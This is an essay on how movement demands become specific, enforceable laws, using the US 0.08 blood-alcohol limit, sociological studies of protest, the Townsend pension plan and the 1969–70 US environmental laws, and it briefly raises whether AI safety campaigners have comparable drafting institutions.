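# How Social Movement Demands Become Specific Laws, and Whether AI Safety Has the Institutions to Do It

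## What does a law contain that a slogan does not?

Social movements have helped bring about many laws on pollution, smoking and weapons. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) defines these movements as organisations and other actors that try to change society through the state by mobilising ordinary citizens over a long period. Marches, lobbying, lawsuits and press conferences all count as movement activity. The definition excludes trade associations because their members already have political power.

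A demand is what a movement publicly asks for, such as clean air, an end to deaths from smoking, or a halt to the arms race. It is usually short and free of legal detail. Laws are longer and include statutes, which legislatures pass; regulations, which government agencies write using powers that a statute gives them; and treaties, which are written agreements that bind the states that join them. To write any of these, somebody has to turn the demand into definitions, deadlines and, usually, numbers.

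AI safety campaigners fear that companies will build artificial intelligence that nobody can control, and that it could kill a vast number of people or end human control over the future. But a court cannot apply a call to pause or ban such systems until someone has decided which systems it covers, how to measure them and who may inspect them.

### The parts of an enforceable rule

Before officials can enforce a rule, they need to know whom it covers, what triggers the duty, what the person must do or refrain from doing, by when, who checks, and what happens after a breach. A gap in any of these makes the rule easy to evade. Without a defined trigger, each case becomes an argument about whether the duty applied at all, and if nobody has the job of checking, breaches go unnoticed.

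The slogan "stop drunk driving" leaves nearly all of this open, and for a long time the law was not much more specific. Early in the history of motoring, legislatures made it an offence to drive under the influence of drink (Allsop, 2015, *Saving Lives by Lowering the Legal Drink-Drive Limit*), but a court had to decide in each case whether the driver had been under the influence.

A limit on blood alcohol replaces that judgment with a measurement. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency for road safety, described two ways to do this in *Alcohol Limits for Drivers* (1991). Under a presumptive law, the court presumes that a driver above the limit was impaired, but the driver may try to prove otherwise. Under a per se law, driving above the limit is itself the offence, however well the person was driving.

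The per se limit of 0.08 per cent, which every US state had by 2004, has all the parts of an enforceable rule. It prohibits any person from operating a motor vehicle with an alcohol concentration of 0.08 or more. Federal regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013) define "operating" as driving or being in actual physical control of the vehicle, so someone sitting drunk at the wheel of a parked car can commit the offence. They define alcohol concentration as grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood or per 210 litres of breath. Because the limit is defined directly for breath as well as blood, a defendant has less room to dispute how a breath reading converts to blood alcohol.

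The duty is not to drive in that condition, and it starts on the day the state's law takes effect. Texas passed its law in May 1999, and it took effect that September. Police check drivers with a breath test, which the invention of the breathalyser in 1954 made practical. If a driver breaks the law, prosecutors need no evidence of impairment beyond the reading, as *Preventing Impaired Driving* explains. Many states also let the officer take the driver's licence on the spot, pending a hearing or trial.

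American states set their own blood-alcohol limits for ordinary drivers, so Congress wrote a rule for the states. It was part of the annual transport spending act, which President Bill Clinton signed on 23 October 2000. Each state had to enact and enforce a 0.08 per se law by 1 October 2003, the start of fiscal year 2004. NHTSA checked compliance by reading the text of each state's law. If a state fell short, the Secretary of Transportation had to withhold part of its federal road-building money: 2 per cent in the first year, then 4, then 6, then 8 per cent from fiscal 2007 onwards, according to the U.S. Code's *Safety incentives to prevent operation of motor vehicles by intoxicated persons* (2001). A state that complied within four years got the money back; otherwise it lost the money permanently. The penalty remains in the U.S. Code's *Title 23—Highways*, at 6 per cent since fiscal 2012.

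Congress described the required offence in one sentence, and NHTSA and the Federal Highway Administration then had to decide which state laws would satisfy it. Their regulation, published in the Federal Register (2003), lists the conditions. Police must be able to enforce the limit without first citing the driver for something else. The same limit must apply to any power to revoke licences. Driving at 0.08 must be the state's standard drunk-driving offence, or equivalent to it.

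Rhode Island passed a 0.08 law in 2000 that did not meet these conditions. *Legislative History of .08 Per Se Laws* (Rodriguez-Iglesias, Wiliszowski and Lacey, 2001) reports that NHTSA's lawyers rejected it because a first offence was not a crime and a driver at 0.08 faced lighter penalties than a driver at 0.10. A campaigner counting the states with 0.08 laws would still have included Rhode Island.

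The dates show how much the consequence of a breach matters. Congress first tried paying for the same result in 1998, offering $500 million in grants over six years to states that adopted a 0.08 limit. Sixteen states already had such laws, and by October 2000 the offer had persuaded two more and the District of Columbia. Congress then threatened to withhold highway money, and by August 2003 another twenty-six states had passed conforming laws, according to the Federal Register. The grants were still available to these later states, and the evidence for 0.08 had also improved by then, but the gap between two states and twenty-six is still large.

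### Where the number came from, and who pushed for it

Indiana set the first American blood alcohol limit for drivers in 1939, at 0.15 per cent, and many states adopted the same figure on the advice of the American Medical Association. *CDC Grand Rounds* (Degutis, Sleet and colleagues, 2014), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that states began lowering their limits to 0.10 in the 1960s as evidence mounted. Much of that evidence came from Grand Rapids, Michigan, where researchers in 1962 and 1963 measured how the risk of a collision rose with a driver's blood alcohol. Until then some people had argued that a few drinks improved driving.

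Britain was the first of the two countries to write 0.08 into national law, in 1967. Allsop, who had reanalysed the Grand Rapids data, thinks four facts probably decided the choice by Barbara Castle, then Minister of Transport. The average risk of a collision at 0.08 was roughly double the sober risk. Other countries were using or considering limits in that range. The public and Parliament could plausibly accept it, partly because most people could have three small drinks and stay under. And 0.08 was the level at which the published data showed an increased risk with the conventional 95 per cent confidence. The doubling later turned out to understate the danger of driving at 0.08, because it counted every collision, including the many in which nobody was hurt. According to estimates for Britain from 1997, a driver at 0.08 was 12.4 times as likely to die in a collision as a sober driver.

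In 1988, the US Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to find the blood alcohol concentration at which the law should deem a driver to be under the influence. NHTSA reported in 1991 that no level divides safe drivers from dangerous ones, because performance declines from the first measurable alcohol. It still recommended 0.08 as an interim limit for states thinking of lowering theirs. At regional workshops, it had asked police, judges and state officials how they would cope with limits of 0.08, 0.04 and zero, and concluded that they could adapt to 0.08 with few problems but would have great difficulty with the other two. By 1992 it was recommending 0.08 to every state. The choice of 0.08 was therefore based partly on how risk rises with alcohol, and a good deal on what courts could handle and voters would accept.

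A woman founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter. Britain had by then had a 0.08 limit for thirteen years. Federal law barred NHTSA from spending its money on lobbying for bills, but MADD had people who could do it. In MADD's *20 Years Ago, .08 BAC National Standard Signed Into Law* (2020), Millie Webb, the organisation's president in 2000, recalled losing her four-year-old daughter and baby nephew to a driver at 0.08, which was not then a crime where it happened. In Congress, Representative Nita Lowey and Senator Frank Lautenberg worked on the measure for more than five years. Insurers, car makers and doctors backed the limit. The alcohol and hospitality industries fought it, and opponents argued that it would criminalise social drinkers while missing the heavy drinkers who were the real problem.

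The first attempt at a penalty failed in 1998, when the Senate included one in its transport spending bill, the House did not, and the negotiators who reconciled the two bills took it out. The next year the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that the evidence did not conclusively show that 0.08 laws by themselves reduced crashes. CDC and an expert task force then reviewed the research. Across the nine studies that met their standard, deaths fell by a median of 7 per cent, which suggested that 0.08 laws nationwide could save 400 to 600 lives a year.

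Accounts differ on what turned the vote. Degutis and colleagues give the scientific review part of the credit. Clinton (2000), in *Remarks on the Establishment of a National Drunk Driving Standard*, said the victory came mostly from bereaved families who told their stories until the lobbyists lost. Both accounts may well be right, though neither source is disinterested, since Degutis and colleagues were CDC staff describing CDC's work and Clinton was thanking his guests.

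The fight over the number continued. Utah, which in 1983 was the first state to adopt 0.08, moved to 0.05 in 2018. *Utah's Move from 0.08 to 0.05 BAC Per Se Policy* (Li, Fell and colleagues, 2026) compared Utah with the states around it and found a significant fall in drunk-driving deaths. MADD, the motorists' association AAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, now want 0.05 everywhere. AAA's *0.05 BAC Per Se* (2026) estimates that this could save about 1,302 lives a year.

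### Four stages, three streams and six jobs

One common account, from Amenta and colleagues, divides the making of a law into four stages: agenda setting, when lawmakers come to feel they must act on an issue; the content of the bill; its passage; and implementation, when officials put it into effect. Protest seems to matter most at the first stage. The stages can overlap or run out of order. For example, a 1982 federal grant programme already offered a bonus to states that adopted a 0.08 blood-alcohol limit, so the content existed at the federal level eighteen years before Congress passed a penalty for states that refused it. Implementation then took the states another three or four years.

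The American political scientist John Kingdon was more interested in timing. Carter and Childs summarise his scheme of three independent streams in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*. The problem stream holds matters that might deserve attention, the policy stream holds proposals that people have ready, and the politics stream includes elections, public opinion and pressure groups. Now and then a disaster or political event opens a "policy window", and a person or organisation that Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur has to bring the streams together. Entrepreneurs, he writes, "hook solutions to problems, proposals to political momentum".

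In the 0.08 campaign, the problem was some 15,700 deaths a year in alcohol-related crashes, the proposal was a limit that several states had already tried, and the politics included a president who had called for it in March 1998. MADD and its sponsors in Congress joined the three streams. Kingdon's scheme is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, though, because all three streams were also present in 1998 and the penalty still failed. Kingdon does explain why it helps to have the proposal written before the window opens. Carter and Childs describe a British environmental group whose campaigner drafted a two-page climate bill while ministers still showed little interest in one.

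Both schemes leave open who does the work. Between a demand and a working law there are six jobs, and a body that stands between the movement and the final vote and does one or more of them is an intermediary institution. For 0.08 the work was spread across two countries and four decades:

1. Measuring the harm. The Grand Rapids researchers charted collision risk against blood alcohol.
2. Setting the number. Castle chose 0.08 for Britain, and NHTSA recommended it to the American states.
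3. Drafting the text. Officials at two federal agencies wrote the conditions that a state's law had to meet.
4. Assembling sponsors and votes. Lowey and Lautenberg carried the measure in Congress while MADD brought the families.
5. Checking compliance. Police test drivers' breath, and NHTSA's lawyers read the states' statutes.
6. Enforcing and defending the law. Prosecutors take drivers to court, and supporters have to protect the law itself: in North Dakota in 2003, petitioners for a referendum suspended the state's new 0.08 limit before it could take effect.

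## Do social movements shape the wording of laws, or only put issues on the agenda?

In the campaign for the 0.08 blood-alcohol limit, MADD brought the bereaved families, and officials chose the number and wrote the conditions. Sociologists have long studied whether movements influence laws, but few have looked at who wrote the words. In the broadest count, Amenta and colleagues collected 45 articles on movements' effects on government, published between 2001 and 2009 in the four leading sociology journals and the specialist journal *Mobilization*. The articles covered 54 movements or organisations, whose influence was strong in 18 cases, moderate in 20, weak in 12, absent in 3 and negative in 1.

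Most of the researchers accounted for rival explanations, either statistically or by choosing comparable cases. In 47 of the 50 cases where movements had a positive effect, the size of that effect depended on something besides the movement's own efforts, most often which party was in power.

### Which movements get studied

The totals are a weaker guide to movements in general than they appear, because 31 of the 54 cases concern labour, black civil rights, feminism, nativism and environmentalism, five of the six American movements that the *New York Times* covered most in the twentieth century. Size seems to matter a good deal. Only 3 of the 24 analyses of labour, black civil rights and feminism found weak influence or none, while 13 of the 30 analyses of other movements found weak, no or negative influence. The second figure is the better guide to how a small, young movement is likely to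 do.

Researchers also tend to choose campaigns in which something happened. In 40 of the 54 cases they examined one policy at one time, and they rarely write about petitions that every legislator ignored. Bosi and Uba (2021), in *Collective Action Outcomes*, warn that choosing movements this way may lead scholars to overestimate their influence. This selection also hides changes that happened without a movement. Amenta and colleagues give the example of the US Labor Department's affirmative action rules, which benefited Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians although the organisations representing these groups had made little effort to be included. White ethnic groups did ask for the same benefits, and officials refused.

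One way to avoid this problem is to pick the movements before looking at what they achieved. The sociologist William Gamson did so with a random sample of 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945, and most of them won something. *Was It Worth the Effort* (Giugni 1998) reports that groups with a single issue did better than groups with several. Other researchers reanalysed the same data and found that specific and limited goals also helped. That might mean that demands are easier to pass when they already resemble laws, or only that politicians find small requests easier to grant. Another reanalysis cast serious doubt on Gamson's results and gave more weight to the political situation.

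### Hearings and laws

Some of the most detailed studies are of American environmental protest, because newspapers and congressional records let researchers count protests, hearings and laws year by year. Jon Agnone, then a doctoral student in sociology, compared protests reported in the *New York Times* with 406 pro-environmental laws that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994. According to the University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004), each protest in a given year raised the number of such laws by about 2.2 per cent. Party control and election timing mattered far more, with a bill's chances 75 per cent better when Democrats controlled both houses and more than 200 per cent better in an election year.

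Agnone's published 2007 article extended the period to 1998 and put the effect at 1.2 per cent per protest, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). He also found that public opinion had little effect until protest drew politicians' attention to it. A campaigner in Grist's *Where does our power originate* concluded that one $100,000 round of climate rallies would do more to change federal policy than the $150 million a year that environmental groups spent on advocacy and communications. That claim goes further than the evidence, because Agnone's figure is an average over four decades, and newspapers report marches far more readily than meetings with congressional staff, so his data probably understate what lobbyists did.

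In *Where and How Do Movements Matter*, Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) looked separately at laws and at congressional hearings, where committees question witnesses, and reached a more complicated answer. For the years 1961 to 1990, they collected 482 environmental events from the *New York Times*, including demonstrations, lawsuits and press conferences, and counted the national environmental organisations active each year. Their models controlled for public opinion, media attention, air pollution, elections and party control.

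More organisations meant more hearings in every version of the model. Protest also went with more hearings, but not after the researchers allowed for how many hearings Congress had held the year before. For laws, the separate effects of protest, lobbying and organisation disappeared after the same adjustment. The movement still mattered to legislation, because hearings in one year predicted laws in the next, and the movement had helped to bring about the hearings. Johnson and colleagues found a direct effect on laws only in years when protest and conventional lobbying were both high. The published version, *Movement Organizations, Synergistic Tactics and Environmental Public Policy* (2010), reports the same result.

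Johnson, in *Environmental Movements*, describes a 2008 finding that the size of the movement affected hearings but not the passage of bills, while a wider range of issues and tactics was associated with more hearings and more bills passed. Amenta and colleagues summarise 2009 work by Olzak and Soule, which found that orderly, institutional protest also influenced hearings.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that movements influence hearings more easily than laws because the rules get stricter and the consequences larger at each step towards a law. They borrow this explanation from research on women's suffrage in the American states, where the movement affected what legislatures discussed but had little effect on what they passed. A committee can hold a hearing without committing anyone to anything, but a law needs majorities in both houses and usually the president's signature, and the businesses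 that would bear its costs have strong reason to fight it.

Amenta and colleagues suggest a second reason, that the skills and slogans that draw people to a protest may be of little use in a legislative committee. They add that researchers have mostly measured protest and have studied elections, lawsuits and other slow methods much less. Some of the apparent weakness of movements late in the process may therefore be a weakness of protest in particular.

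### What sceptics and believers measure

Scholars who disagree about the power of movements have often measured different things. Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest*, compared protests by the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements between 1975 and 1995 with government spending, and concluded that movements have "little, if any, impact" on policy. He argues that they have an effect only when protest coincides with allies in government and favourable public opinion. He chose spending because a dollar counts the same every year, while one law may transform a field and another may change little. But spending is a poor measure of bans, limits and duties to publish information, since a law like the 0.08 limit would hardly affect a budget.

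Paul Burstein sees public opinion as the main alternative to movements as an explanation for laws, because elected politicians mostly do what voters want. Giugni cites a 2002 review by Burstein and Linton for the view that the effect of protest shrinks or vanishes once researchers take opinion into account, but Johnson and colleagues report that the same review found no evidence of such a reduction for movement organisations.

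Theda Skocpol, who also doubts that most movements other than labour have much power, compared the 58 largest American membership organisations, about half of them movement groups. She found that those with active branches across the country had influence. Members of Congress represent districts, and a group with only a Washington office and a mailing list has no local branches to press most of them.

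Frank Baumgartner and Christine Mahoney, by contrast, compared a selection of major political issues and found movements influential, mainly in getting government to take an issue up. This is compatible with Giugni's result, since a movement can get an issue onto the agenda without changing the budget. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward studied four movements of poor people in depth and argued that politicians who are unsure of re-election respond to disruption with concessions, such as higher welfare spending (Meyer 2003, *Social Movements and Public Policy*). They also thought that governments usually withdraw the concessions once the disruption ends, so they were not claiming that protest produces durable law.

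### Evidence on the text itself

None of these studies measured the wording of laws. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they counted laws without examining their contents. They think it likely that a movement that helps define a problem also affects which solutions Congress considers, but they did not test this. So the common finding that movements matter most at the agenda stage leaves the question about wording largely open.

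Evidence on who testifies bears a little more directly on wording. *Greening the Congressional record*, a study of witnesses at environmental hearings, found that environmental groups appeared in greater numbers when a committee was considering proposed legislation than when it was exploring or investigating an issue. Other kinds of organisation showed no similar increase. The study attributes the difference to the groups' scientific expertise and perceived legitimacy. *Learning about legislative learning*, a LegBranch piece by the same researchers, explains that earlier work had treated movements mainly as a sign of how strongly voters felt and had neglected the scientific knowledge that movements also produce. Testifying may not change a bill, but it puts a movement's experts in front of the committee while the text can still be changed.

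The choice of sponsor also matters. *Friends or Foes* tracked more than 12,000 environmental bills from 1973 to 1996 and found that they did better when the sponsor's environmental voting record was close to the middle of Congress. A movement may therefore do better with a moderate sponsor than with its strongest supporter in Congress.

Research since 2020 has covered more countries but hasn't changed the findings much. Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020) still described the findings on protest as inconclusive, partly because most researchers study one movement or issue in one country. Galego, in *Social Movements' Influence on Public Policy*, gathered 76 cases, 24 of them American and 14 Brazilian, from 35 studies. Movements did best when they combined direct action, such as demonstrations and lawsuits, with indirect pressure through lobbyists, the media or public opinion. This agrees with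 the American environmental results, but Galego scored each case by whether the movement reached its goal, and 20 cases had no recorded goal.

In Germany, Schürmann (2023) found that more Fridays for Future climate protests in a legislator's district led that legislator to post about climate more often and participate more in parliamentary debates on it. This is again evidence about attention, though the Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for climate protest, cites it as evidence that protest works.

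Researchers have also begun to study agency rules, which counts of hearings and statutes leave out. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* examines 25,000 policy processes in 40 US federal agencies between 1993 and 2020, on the grounds that agencies now make most American law.

### The Townsend Plan

The environmental groups that testified about bills could send scientists, while a pension movement of the 1930s had far more supporters but almost nobody who could defend its figures.

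In 1933 Francis Townsend, a doctor in Long Beach, California, proposed in a local newspaper that the government pay $200 a month to every retired citizen aged 60 or over who had no record of habitual crime, provided they spent each payment within 30 days. According to the Social Welfare History Project, a national sales tax of 2 per cent would fund the plan. An elderly couple would have received $4,800 a year, when average income per head was $374, according to American Heritage. Townsend's organisation gained almost a million members in 1934, Amenta and colleagues report, and within about two years of the plan's publication there were some 7,000 Townsend clubs.

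The movement did get a bill introduced in Congress. A committee drafted it, and John McGroarty, the 73-year-old poet laureate of California, introduced it after winning a seat, according to History News Network. Later versions replaced the sales tax with a tax on transactions.

In early 1935 Congress was considering President Franklin Roosevelt's economic security bill. Townsend asked the House Ways and Means Committee to replace the bill's old-age pensions with McGroarty's text, according to the hearing record in the Social Security Administration's *Economic Security Act*. Under questioning on 12 February, he conceded that it would be "quite impossible" to start paying everyone over 60 at once and suggested beginning with the 75-year-olds, according to the Social Security Administration's *House Hearings*.

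In the Senate he said "I do not claim to be an economist" and asked for a postponement until his expert could attend, but the chairman told him to proceed, according to the transcript kept by the Social Security Administration. Another witness for the plan, a Mr Hudson, had assumed that Congress would correct the bill and objected to questions about its legality, the Social Security Administration transcript shows. When a supporter offered the plan as an amendment on the House floor, another member asked whether this was the McGroarty bill and was told it was "the last one", according to the Congressional Record (1935).

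Poor preparation was part of the trouble. Amenta and colleagues found that the movement's lobbyists in Washington were understaffed and often at odds with the organisers who recruited members. The demand itself also hurt the movement. Meyer points out that organisers have to please both their supporters and the authorities, who pull them in different directions. The round, generous figure of $200 persuaded people to join, but when the movement's bills offered smaller pensions, opponents kept quoting the $200 to turn the public against them.

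Amenta and colleagues conclude that leaders must either adapt their message when they address lawmakers or leave that work to other organisations or sympathetic policymakers. Some movements do adapt their message. Women who campaigned for the right to sit on juries succeeded in states where they gave a clear rationale and concrete evidence for their proposed policy.

Townsend's followers still had an effect. Legislators whom the movement had endorsed increased spending on old-age programmes, and the Social Security Administration notes some evidence that the movement's growth prodded Roosevelt into proposing Social Security. But the plan that became law in August 1935 came from Roosevelt's officials, not Townsend, and it bitterly disappointed the movement. Payments would not begin that year, were much smaller than the $200 a month Townsend wanted, and went only to people who had worked under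 the programme. By 1939 the Townsend bill before the House asked for only $50 to $60 a month, and members still rejected it by 302 votes to 97.

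## How did the American environmental movement's demands become law in 1969 and 1970?

The American environmental movement had far more success with two laws its marchers did not write than Townsend's followers had with their own bill, which they could not defend in Congress. President Richard Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act on 1 January 1970 and the Clean Air Act Amendments, usually called the 1970 Clean Air Act, on 31 December. The first law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. The second created national limits on air pollution and ordered car makers to cut exhaust emissions by 90 per cent.

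### A clause that almost nobody noticed

In the last months of Lyndon Johnson's presidency, Senator Henry Jackson of Washington state, chair of the Senate Interior Committee, wanted expert help on environmental policy but had no money for it. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Addressing the Quiet Crisis*, he asked Russell Train of the Conservation Foundation, a private research body, to pay for a consultant. Train agreed, and Indiana University professor Lynton Caldwell began advising the committee.

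Jackson introduced his bill on 18 February 1969, three weeks after an oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California. The bill would have directed the Secretary of the Interior to carry out ecological research and set up a three-member Council on Environmental Quality to advise the president. It did not require a review of individual projects, so an agency could still have planned a dam or highway without one.

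The committee held one day of hearings, on 16 April. Interior Secretary Walter Hickel opposed the bill, arguing that the White House was setting up its own council. Train, who by then worked for Hickel, supported the bill but sat beside him and kept quiet. Train later helped change the administration's mind, partly by pointing out that Congress would pass the bill anyway.

Caldwell testified the same day. He told the senators that a statement of desirable outcomes would achieve little without an "action-forcing mechanism", and that the country needed "something that is firm, clear, and operational". He wanted agencies to be required to evaluate environmental effects in their proposals, licensing bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission to have environmental requirements to apply, and the Bureau of the Budget to scrutinise public works. An action-forcing provision requires an official to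 take a specific step that somebody else can check.

The committee's report of 9 July contained a version of his idea. The agency in charge of any federal action that significantly affected the human environment would have to study the effects, consider how to reduce the harm, and decide whether the need for the action justified any irreversible damage. In the final Act this became the duty to write what is now called an environmental impact statement.

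Jackson mentioned "action-forcing" procedures on the Senate floor the next day without explaining them, and the Senate passed the bill within hours. The House passed a version in September with no such clause. In negotiations between the two chambers, the House side got the words "to the fullest extent possible" added to the duty, and agencies had to consult the new council but did not need its approval.

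The December debates were mostly about the council. Edmund Muskie of Maine, the senator who knew most about pollution law, thought that environmental agencies would judge the impact of each project, but the bill did not provide for that. George Fallon, who chaired the House committee responsible for roads, asked whether the council would interfere in specific projects. The sponsors correctly replied that it would not, but the new duty fell on the road-building agency itself. The historian J. Brooks Flippen, whom the Federal Highway Administration quotes, found that nobody in the White House saw the clause's significance either.

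This inattention may have helped the clause pass. Agencies that built roads and licensed reactors would have had strong reasons to fight it if they had understood it, and Caldwell's text was part of a bill that few politicians wanted to oppose.

### Calvert Cliffs

The Act set no consequence for an agency that ignored the duty, and it gave nobody an express right to sue. Opponents of projects sued anyway, under the general law that lets courts review agency decisions. The most important early case concerned the Calvert Cliffs nuclear power station, then under construction on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland.

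The Atomic Energy Commission's rules required an applicant's environmental report to accompany its file through licensing, but the hearing board did not have to consider the report unless an outside party raised the issue. A local coalition challenged these rules, and the federal appeals court in Washington rejected them in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that Congress had not intended the Act to be a "paper tiger". The court required the commission to weigh environmental costs itself, even if no one objected.

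The court also read "to the fullest extent possible" as a demanding standard that excused an agency only if another statute conflicted with the duty, although House negotiators had added those words to soften the clause. After Calvert Cliffs, a campaign group that found a serious gap in an impact statement could hope to stop a project until the agency filled it. The group could not make the agency choose the cleaner option, because the Act governs how officials reach a decision and leaves the decision to them.

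### Why the earlier air laws failed

Federal air pollution law began in 1955 with a two-page act. According to Daniels, Follett and Davis in *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, it funded research, spread the findings and offered help to states that volunteered to address their air pollution. It set no limits or deadlines and did not require any government to act.

Congress gave federal officials a small role in regulating air pollution in 1963 and extended it to cars in 1965. The Air Quality Act of 1967 left states to set standards region by region. By 1970 the government had designated fewer than three dozen regions out of an expected hundred or more, and no state had a full pollution control programme, according to *The Clean Air Act of 1970* (Rogers, 1990). Paul Rogers, who chaired the House subcommittee that handled the 1970 bill, describes its national standards and fixed deadlines as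 a deliberate response to these failures and rejects the idea that Congress wrote them in a panic after Earth Day.

Public pressure was still intense. Nearly one American in ten took part in the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. In White House polls, voters ranked the environment behind only the Vietnam War and the economy among their concerns. In May 1971, 77 per cent of people polled for the White House said the authorities should close factories that kept breaking pollution laws, and 45 per cent would shut down polluters even if it put many of their neighbours out of work.

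Muskie, a Democrat who chaired the Senate's pollution subcommittee, was Nixon's most likely challenger in 1972. Nixon told his aide John Whitaker not to try to "out-clean" Muskie because it could not be done, but he wanted a credible record of his own. In February 1970 he sent Congress a 37-point programme that called for national air quality standards.

Muskie, the Senate's leading environmentalist, had resisted national standards, warning in 1968 against "the straitjacket of Federal standards". He feared that a national standard would end up as weak as the most reluctant state would accept. He changed his mind over the following months, partly because it was hard to justify a health-based standard that protected people in one region better than people in another. One of the law's central features therefore came from a conservative administration.

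### Where the 90 per cent came from

The Natural Resources Council of Maine records that the House passed a bill close to Nixon's proposals by 374 votes to 1. Muskie's subcommittee then rewrote it and added a requirement that new cars emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975 than 1970 models were allowed. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90 per cent by 1976.

The size of the cut came from scientists at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), which then housed the federal air pollution agency. They had estimated how far car emissions must fall for the air to be safe to breathe. Senator Thomas Eagleton of Missouri called these estimates a key element of the information behind the law when he opened a hearing printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Implementation of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970* (1972). HEW had produced the estimates to support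 an agreement, reached at the White House in 1969, that car makers would cut emissions by 1980 so that the air could meet health standards by 1990.

The estimates were 92.5 per cent for carbon monoxide, 93.6 per cent for nitrogen oxides and 99 per cent for hydrocarbons, so 90 per cent was probably a round figure for all three. But HEW measured its cuts from cars with no emission controls, and Congress measured from 1970 models, which already had some. Edward Cole, the president of General Motors, worked out the difference in a protest letter to Muskie, which is in the Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970* (1970). Put on the same footing, as cuts from uncontrolled cars, the figures look like this:

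| Pollutant | Needed for health (HEW) | Government's earlier proposal for 1975 (Cole) | The Senate bill (Cole) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 99% | 95% | 98% |
| Carbon monoxide | 92.5% | 86% | 97.5% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 93.6% | no figure | 90% |

The bill's limits were close to the scientists' estimates for hydrocarbons and slightly looser for nitrogen oxides. Its carbon monoxide limit was much stricter, allowing cars to emit only a third as much as HEW thought safe. Cole complained that many people took the bill to mean a 90 per cent cut from the original level of pollution.

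The deadline had a weaker technical basis than the percentage. Congress moved HEW's 1980 goal up five years. Ernest Starkman, a vice president of General Motors, told Eagleton's 1972 hearing, with some reservations, that HEW's estimates were reasonable "for the long term". But he argued that the statutory limits were stricter than health required, and cited a federal committee that put the cost of vehicle regulations from 1967 to 1985 at $95.1 billion and the benefits at no more than $46.3 billion.

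### Deadlines meant to force invention

Eagleton pressed for deadlines. John Middleton, who ran the federal air pollution agency, told him the law should allow "a reasonable time" because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. "I am trying to force the state of the art," Eagleton replied, according to a newspaper report reprinted in the Congressional Record (1970).

Lawyers later called this approach technology forcing. Regulators normally set limits at what the best available equipment can achieve. Congress instead based the limits on what health required, set a deadline, and left industry to find the means. Muskie had "technical feasibility" removed from the bill because, he said, such tests had led to inadequate standards. The Senate report stated that existing factories must meet the standard or close.

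Eagleton, who did not claim to know that the car makers would succeed, told his colleagues behind closed doors that Congress might well amend the date in a few years, but that without a date the work would drag on into the 1990s. Howard Baker of Tennessee, a Republican with great faith in engineers, added that a date in the statute would spare officials from constant lobbying for extensions. Senators had grounds to doubt the industry's pleas. Daniels and colleagues report that during one meeting, a General Motors technical employee followed Thomas Jorling, the committee's Republican counsel, into the men's room and told him that the company could make clean cars if the senators required them.

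Jorling and Leon Billings, Muskie's staff director, drafted the text to reflect what the senators wanted. Jorling had studied ecology as well as law, and Billings brought political knowledge. They believed that officials with discretion would delay or do nothing, so they changed "may" to "shall". They also cut adverbs such as "significantly" because lawyers could argue over them. Billings recorded Cole's complaint that no senator on the committee had read the bill and that only Billings understood it. But Cole had an obvious motive for saying so, and the surviving meeting notes show senators arguing over details.

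Under the finished Act, the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had thirty days to publish air quality standards, and each state then had nine months to submit a plan for meeting them. If a state failed, the federal government had to step in. The maximum penalties included prison.

### Citizen suits

The word "shall" would order the EPA to act, but Jorling recalled discussing with Baker who could make the agency comply if it did nothing, and concluding that there was no remedy. The solution came from Joseph Sax, a law professor at the University of Michigan, who had been arguing that ordinary citizens should be able to take environmental cases to court. The state of Michigan had already tried this on a smaller scale. Sax took the idea to Michigan's Senator Philip Hart, Muskie's closest friend in the Senate. According to Billings, Muskie hated it but put it to the subcommittee as a favour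 to Hart. Baker and Eagleton became its strongest supporters.

Section 304, as the committee wrote it, let any citizen sue a polluter for breaking a standard, or a federal official for failing to carry out a duty under the Act. For most violations, the citizen first had to notify the authorities and the polluter, so that officials could act themselves. Successful plaintiffs could recover legal costs but not damages, and courts could make anyone who brought a harassing case pay the other side's costs. Since the standards would already exist, a judge would only have to decide whether someone had broken them.

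In a speech in the Congressional Record (1970), Senator Roman Hruska of Nebraska said he had learned of the section less than six hours earlier. He objected that Congress had never before assumed that the executive would fail to carry out a law, and he predicted that lawsuits would overwhelm the courts and paralyse the agency. Muskie replied that no enforcement body, however well staffed, could watch every source of pollution in the country, and that most citizens would be satisfied if their notice prompted officials to act. The Senate passed the bill the next day, 73 to 0.

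Hruska's prediction of paralysis was too pessimistic, but he was right that the section assumed officials might not do their jobs. It also gave campaigners a permanent role in enforcement.

### Who made the Clean Air Act?

The bill then went to negotiations with the House, where White House aides worked quietly to weaken it. They wanted to remove the 1975 date and the provision for citizen suits, preferably without Nixon publicly asking for this. House negotiators eventually offered to accept the date if car makers could have unlimited extensions. Some senators were ready to compromise, but Muskie told them he would rather let the bill die. The House gave way, and the final Act allowed one extension of a single year.

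Daniels and colleagues conclude that many of the Act's most important provisions came from closed-door meetings where most participants were not environmentalists. Every member and aide on the subcommittee was a white man. The evidence on who proposed what is strong, because notes of many sessions survive. The evidence on outside influence is weaker, because it depends heavily on what Billings and Jorling remembered about their own achievements forty years later. Billings said the senators worked without lobbyists, but car executives met the committee, insiders sent it company documents, and Muskie told the Senate that legal scholars and several organisations had testified in favour of citizen suits. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's group had also attacked Muskie that spring over the weakness of the 1967 act, which gave him another reason to refuse compromises.

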